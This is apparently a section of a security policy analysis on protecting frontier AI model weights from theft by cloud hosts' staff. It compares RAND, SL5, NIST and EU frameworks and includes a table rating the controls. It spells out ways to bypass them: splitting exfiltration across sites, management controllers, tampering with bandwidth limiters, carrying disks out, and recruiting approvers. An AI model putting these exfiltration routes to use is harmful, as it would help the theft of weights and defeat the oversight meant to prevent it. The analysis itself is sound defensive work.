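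Other cases fit the rule. Volkswagen could falsify its cars' results in a laboratory test but not on the road. Linwei Ding could falsify Google's door records but not the monitoring that detected his unusual activity. The State Department caught Storm-0558 with a log that the hackers could not edit. We can't use these cases to estimate how often the rule holds, because there are only a few of them and they became public because some control eventually worked.

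The rule sometimes counts a control as adequate when it isn't, because the control also has to be on the route the thief takes. Even a log that no host employee can edit won't record a thief who bypasses the software it covers.

Judging a control only by whether attackers could defeat it can also be too harsh, because defeating a control takes people, and each one adds to the risk of exposure. If each participant independently has a 1 per cent chance per year of revealing the theft, the chance of exposure within five years is about 63 per cent with 20 participants and about 22 per cent with five. A control that forces the organisers to involve 15 more people may therefore deter them, even though they could defeat it.

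A control that the host can switch off is also useful if the developer would notice. If Anthropic owned a camera in Amazon's data hall and the picture went dark, Anthropic would know immediately. But equipment also fails on its own. Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft guide from the US standards agency NIST, write that hardware failures in large AI data centres happen daily and sometimes hourly. If a site had 300 unexplained outages a year and one of them hid a theft, a developer that could investigate only 30 would have a 10 per cent chance of examining that one.

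### SL3 and the gap at SL4

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 controls for reaching SL3, adapted from NIST's general catalogue. They address 31 methods of attack that RAND considers highly feasible, and are designed to be introduced gradually within six to 12 months. An earlier assessment put leading AI companies at roughly SL3 already. If that is right, few of the controls would be new to them, and the timetable is mainly useful for companies further behind.

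RAND aims these controls at organised cybercrime and insiders. In its description of the framework, RAND doesn't specify whether an Amazon technician counts as an insider when the weights belong to Anthropic. If Amazon adopted the same controls, the technician would face many of the same obstacles as Anthropic's own staff. But Amazon would be running the controls, so they would not protect against its executives.

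SL4 is probably the most relevant level for hosted weights, because OC4, RAND's category for hundred-person operations, is a reasonable guess for a sanctioned operation and the minimum for a state that recruits a cloud employee. Yet the two newest sets of controls skip SL4. RAND's list stops at SL3, and Thiergart and colleagues wrote theirs for SL5. A developer that wants SL4 therefore has no detailed list of controls for it. The developer also lacks the physically tamper-resistant enclaves that SL4 requires.

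### The SL5 Standard

Thiergart and colleagues published version 0.1 of their standard in March 2026. They want AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore concentrates on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips.

The weights stay in "weight enclaves", isolated parts of a network that has no connection to the outside world. These are larger than the enclaves inside a processor, and a company may have several. Each weight enclave must be in a single facility and can run only code that the company has tested and signed. Programmers can't work interactively inside it. Special hardware limits how fast data can leave, so that a thief who gets past every other control still can't remove the weights quickly enough for them to be useful.

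Thiergart and colleagues allow only people with the highest of five clearance levels to enter the secure area without an escort, and require two authorised people to be present at all times. Everyone else, including a vendor's technicians, must be escorted continuously. These rules therefore cover a host's staff based on what they can access, regardless of who employs them. Holden Karnofsky had argued for the same principle, but he used it to defend an exclusion.

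An accelerator must also control access to its own memory, whereas Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the server's main processor for this. Thiergart and colleagues also worry about programs that are harmless individually but leak data when run in a particular order. Chipmakers have to design these protections before they manufacture a chip, and Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether suitable accelerators will be ready in time.

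An SL5 network contains no publicly accessible systems, which is its main drawback for a developer that sells access to its models. Thiergart and colleagues had in mind an AI company whose best models mostly do research inside the company. An SL5 network could protect an unreleased model, but Claude could not answer the public's questions from inside one.

The standard also lets a company certify its own buildings through its chief security officer or a site security manager. Thiergart and colleagues list this as an open question because it may provide much less assurance than government accreditation. A certificate signed by the host's own security chief would not protect against the host's executives.

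### NIST and the European Code

NIST released Guo and Tomlinson's draft, SP 800-239, for public comment in July 2026. SP 800-239 covers the computing environment and leaves personnel, buildings and the supply chain to other work. A host's employees are therefore only partly in scope. The draft lists employees, contractors and administrators among the insiders who could steal a model, but it does not cover vetting them or controlling physical access.

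Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way "Trust Dilemma" in shared data centres. Users want to keep their data private, the model's owner wants to protect the weights, and the operator has to guard against malicious customers. They say establishing trust among all three is challenging, and suggest combining zero-trust networks with confidential computing. An attacker who administers the policy engine can approve their own request, so Guo and Tomlinson are too optimistic when they write that zero trust prevents an attacker from stealing the model even if one component is compromised.

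A former state hacker's skills are more useful on the layers below the operating system. Most servers contain a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets administrators restart the machine and update its firmware remotely. It has its own network and works independently of the server's main software. A developer that monitors only its own software could miss what an administrator does through the controller.

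The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published by the Commission in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers of the most capable models who sign the Code promise to define which attackers, including insiders, their security should stop. Its measures include background checks on employees and contractors who might obtain access to unreleased weights, limits on entry to data centres, and confidential computing where appropriate. The Code leaves unclear whether a cloud provider's technician counts as a contractor. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have also signed it, but as developers of their own models, so their promises cover their own weights, not their customers'.

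Companies can also certify themselves against older security standards, but these may not suit AI data centres. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) surveyed widely used standards, such as ISO 27001 and SOC 2, and concluded that they were not designed for AI training. The standards rely on inspecting traffic at points that don't exist in the fast links between accelerators, and some ordinary monitoring methods may not work at those speeds. The Foundation considered data centres that one company owns and uses for training. A rented data centre that serves customers has the same links and more parties to keep apart, so the gaps are probably at least as large there.

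### What developers now promise

Under version 3.4 of its policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic commits to keeping protections at least as strong as its ASL-3 measures, which include security controls, and to publishing updates in its risk reports. Security at roughly SL4 is still only a recommendation for the whole industry.

Even Anthropic's recommendation may not cover a hostile cloud provider. It would base the required level of security on the strongest attackers not bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime. Companies inside the regime "would not need to be treated as threats to each other's model weights". Amazon, Google and Microsoft would presumably be inside it, since they all train their own models. The exception makes sense if the aim is to prevent catastrophes, because a thief who follows the same safety rules adds less danger. But a developer could then follow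 the recommendation in full without protecting its weights from a theft approved by its cloud provider.

Anthropic's new text also doesn't settle the old argument about who is an insider. Its recommendation on insiders mentions "employees and contractors" and mainly addresses people who misuse a model from within the company. Someone who repairs servers for Amazon may or may not be a contractor in this sense.

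Anthropic says that by April 2026 it had launched research projects on ambitious and possibly unconventional security. Its policy describes their purpose as unprecedented protection against the world's best-resourced attackers. Anthropic also intends to collect logs of all its critical development work and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by insiders. Those logs would help detect malicious insiders at Anthropic, but would cover a cloud provider's staff only where their actions leave a trace in Anthropic's systems.

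Anthropic's Transparency Hub, updated in July 2026, comes closest to a public statement about hosts. Vendors that host Anthropic's infrastructure must have a documented security programme, undergo independent audits and hold recognised certifications. Anthropic also protects its models with two-party controls. The vendor requirements should rule out a careless host, but an auditor who checks a company against a general standard isn't looking for a theft that the company's executives ordered. The certifications may also miss risks specific to AI if they include the standards that the Foundation for American Innovation surveyed.

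In 2024, before it had to apply ASL-3, Anthropic described plans for a less common defence, which was to install decoys, including fake model weights, to expose intruders. A thief can't switch off the alarm without knowing which file is fake, so decoys should work quite well against someone searching through storage. They would not catch a team at the cloud provider that directly accesses the memory of a machine it knows is running Claude.

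The other two leading developers have published less specific promises. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) lists zero-trust principles, minimal access rights and outside audits among possible controls for models with "High" capability. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) recommends security levels based on RAND's, up to about SL4 for models that could automate AI research. Neither framework makes a separate promise about theft by a cloud provider's staff. This matters less for Google DeepMind, because its parent company owns most of the data centres it uses. OpenAI rents from companies it also competes with, so it has much the same problem as Anthropic.

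### Why vetting and two-person approval are not enough

Vetting is most useful against people who already have something to hide when they apply. Thiergart and colleagues would have every employee fill in a long disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearances. Employees at the lowest level would be rechecked every 18 months and those at the highest every 13. Employees at the middle level would have to report foreign contacts, and those one level higher would also have to report travel. Privacy laws in states such as California and Illinois may limit this kind of monitoring. Thiergart and colleagues have not settled how to screen foreign citizens to the same standard.

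A state can prepare for such checks. RAND notes that many employers look for similar things in a candidate, so an intelligence service can train people in advance and choose the target company later. A recruiter can also approach an existing employee under a false identity, with a story that suits the employee's beliefs. For example, even someone who answered every question on the disclosure form honestly might agree to help what seems to be a campaign to slow AI down if they think it is advancing too quickly.

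Even governments fail to detect malicious insiders. Ana Montes spied for Cuba from inside the US intelligence community for well over a decade. According to RAND, the Cubans recruited her because she opposed American policy in Central America. Private companies will probably do worse at detecting such people, because they have fewer records to search than the government did.

Two-person approval doesn't depend on knowing who is disloyal. If 100 people at a site have suitable access, and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of being open to recruitment, the chance that at least one is open to it is about 63 per cent, and the chance that at least two are is about 26 per cent. Requiring two people therefore more than halves the chance that the site has enough potential recruits for a state to use. This reduction is useful but much smaller than many people would expect, because the chance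 that two particular employees are both open to recruitment is only 1 in 10,000, but the state can recruit any two of the 100.

NIST advises companies to consider rotating the people who approve each other's work. If a site with 100 staff paired them at random every day, two employees recruited by a state would work together about once in 99 working days. A patient state could wait for one shared shift, but waiting would be impractical if the theft needed many. An employee acting alone would have a harder time, because they would have to ask a colleague for help and the colleague might report them.

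The second person also has to understand the work, which Microsoft's digital escorts often did not. If the host chooses both people, its executives can pick two who will cooperate.

A developer could improve on this by supplying one of the two approvers. Thiergart and colleagues suggest enforcing joint approval with cryptography, so that each person holds part of a secret and neither can act alone. If Anthropic held one part, Amazon's executives could not complete the approval themselves. But this works only for actions that require the secret, such as decrypting a stored copy of the weights. Amazon controls physical access to its servers, so its staff could still reach a running one without Anthropic's approval.

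### How much time a bandwidth limit buys

Limiting the rate of outgoing data slows the theft of weights because the files are large. A 1-terabyte file is 8 trillion bits, so it takes about 2.2 hours to send at 1 gigabit per second and about 9.3 days at 10 megabits per second.

The last column of the table shows what happens if a thief takes a different tenth of the file from each of ten sites.

| Limit at each site | 1 terabyte from one site | 1 terabyte split across ten sites |
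|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 2.2 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 22 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 9.3 days |

Developers therefore need to set the limit for all the sites combined. Few lone technicians could reach ten sites, but an engineer who manages software across the whole network might, and a sanctioned operation certainly could. Thieves could also compress the weights, with some loss of quality. A file a quarter of the size would take 2.3 days to send out of a single site at 10 megabits per second.

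A slow link can still serve many customers. If a token takes up about four bytes, 10 megabits per second is enough for roughly 310,000 tokens per second, though images and other overhead would reduce this. A thief who used the whole link to copy the weights would cut off the customers and attract attention, while one who used only 1 per cent of it would need about two and a half years, by which time the model would be badly out of date.

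Thiergart and colleagues do not give a figure for the limit on outbound data. They say it should depend on the model's size and on the attacker, and that it only works if the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave. To save capacity, they suggest removing a model's private reasoning from its answers before the answers leave. The limit also makes it harder to move weights between sites legitimately, because any transfer above it has to travel on encrypted disks. Guo and Tomlinson mention rate-limited gateways as an option for some high-security data centres, but they give no figures either.

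A limit on outbound traffic is a strong defence against a lone employee who can only send data over the network, but it fails against an attacker who controls the limiter. The host usually runs the switches and cables, so a team acting with the host's approval could raise the limit, report the old traffic figures to the developer, or send the data over a separate link, such as the network for baseboard management controllers if that network isn't also limited.

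A limit on outgoing bandwidth doesn't stop someone from copying data at the machine and carrying it out on a terabyte disk, which fits in a pocket. The thief would still have to get readable weights onto the disk and past the guards, which is difficult for a lone technician but much easier if the guards have instructions to cooperate. A developer could install its own sealed limiter, which would help against the host's network engineers, but the owner of the building could still bypass it by laying another cable.

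### Keys, outside observers and separate buildings

Decryption keys held by the developer protect the stored file against all three attackers, as long as the attackers can't break into the key service. The keys don't protect the copy in a running server, and a sanctioned team that can forge attestation might get the service to release a key. The developer can prevent further copies from loading at a suspicious site by refusing to send keys there, but it can't take back a copy that someone has already read.

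An outside observer is valuable because the host can't give that person orders. The observer could be an employee of the developer, an auditor or a government inspector. Money doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. If Anthropic wanted an observer on duty at all hours at 50 of Amazon's sites, it would need about five people per site, or 250 in total. At an assumed $200,000 each, they would cost $50 million a year, less than half a per cent of the roughly $11 billion a year that Anthropic has agreed to spend with Amazon. A much bigger obstacle might be Amazon's objection to a customer's observers watching its staff, especially in buildings that also serve other customers.

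Inspectors with legal powers would not need the host's permission to inspect. RAND has examined how compliance regimes in the nuclear, chemical and health-care sectors enforce security standards, and how AI companies could strengthen their own practices. An inspector who can arrive unannounced is harder to deceive than an auditor whose visit the host has arranged. But inspections are occasional, and a theft that might take a few days could happen between them.

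A developer that runs its own data centre no longer faces a threat from a host's executives. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built SL5 sites for running finished models. The sites would use data diodes, which let information pass in only one direction, and engineers would prove mathematically that the most important components work as intended. RAND thinks companies could build such sites now with proven technology. It recommends them for national security, emergency services and pilot projects, because limited connections, fixed software and restricted entry make them impractical for general use.

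Unlike the networks in the SL5 Standard, these sites could answer some requests from outside. They would suit a small number of very dangerous models better than a service with millions of users. An ordinary data centre under the developer's control would be more practical, but would take years and a great deal of money to build. Anthropic's plan to lease capacity in buildings that partners operate would not achieve the same separation.

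Running its own site does not protect a developer from its employees, whom a state can also recruit, or from the contractors who still have to repair the cooling and clean the rooms. According to RAND, thieves once posed as overnight janitors at the London offices of Sumitomo Mitsui, a Japanese bank, and installed devices that recorded what people typed.

### Which combinations are adequate

A competent host can probably protect model weights adequately against a lone employee today. It needs to separate physical work from software work, require a second person who understands the job, and use confidential computing with keys that the developer holds. A former state hacker would be more likely to find a mistake in one of these defences, but would usually have to defeat several without help.

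The same measures are less dependable against an employee whom a state has recruited or placed, because the state can supply any skill or accomplice the employee lacks. A strict bandwidth limit and outside observers would make the theft slower and easier to notice. Even then, the protection would probably fall short of SL4 until chips resist physical tampering.

No measure that the host controls is adequate against a theft that the host itself has approved. A developer that has to rent should prefer chips from a company other than the host, hold its own encryption keys and station its own observers at the site. The organisers would then have to involve more people and take more risks, which may be enough to deter a company with a great deal to lose. To prevent the theft rather than only deter it, a developer should keep its weights out of that host's buildings.

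In the table, "strong" means that a measure would probably stop most attempts along the route it covers, "partial" that it would stop some or delay them, and "weak" that the attacker could usually get around it. The ratings are judgements and assume that each measure is properly installed. The cost of confidential computing comes from Asad and Grunseid's tests.

| Measure | Lone employee | Recruited or placed employee | Sanctioned operation | Main cost | What it leaves open |
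|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vetting | partial | weak | none | slower hiring and less privacy for staff | people who change after joining, and well-prepared agents |
| Two-person approval | strong | partial | none, or partial if the developer supplies one person | extra staff on every shift | two recruits, or a route that needs no approval |
| Bandwidth limits | strong | partial | weak | slower transfers between sites | disks, unmonitored links and theft from many sites |
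| Confidential computing | strong | partial | weak | 1 to 3 per cent of output if well configured, plus engineering work | physical attacks, and chips that the host designed |
| Developer-held keys | strong for stored copies | strong for stored copies | partial | a key service that must always be available | the readable copy in a running machine |
| Independent monitoring | partial | partial | partial | staff at each site and the host's consent | thefts that look like faults, or that observers notice too late |
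| Developer-run sites | strong against host staff | partial | strong | construction, and less choice of location | the developer's own employees, suppliers and contractors |
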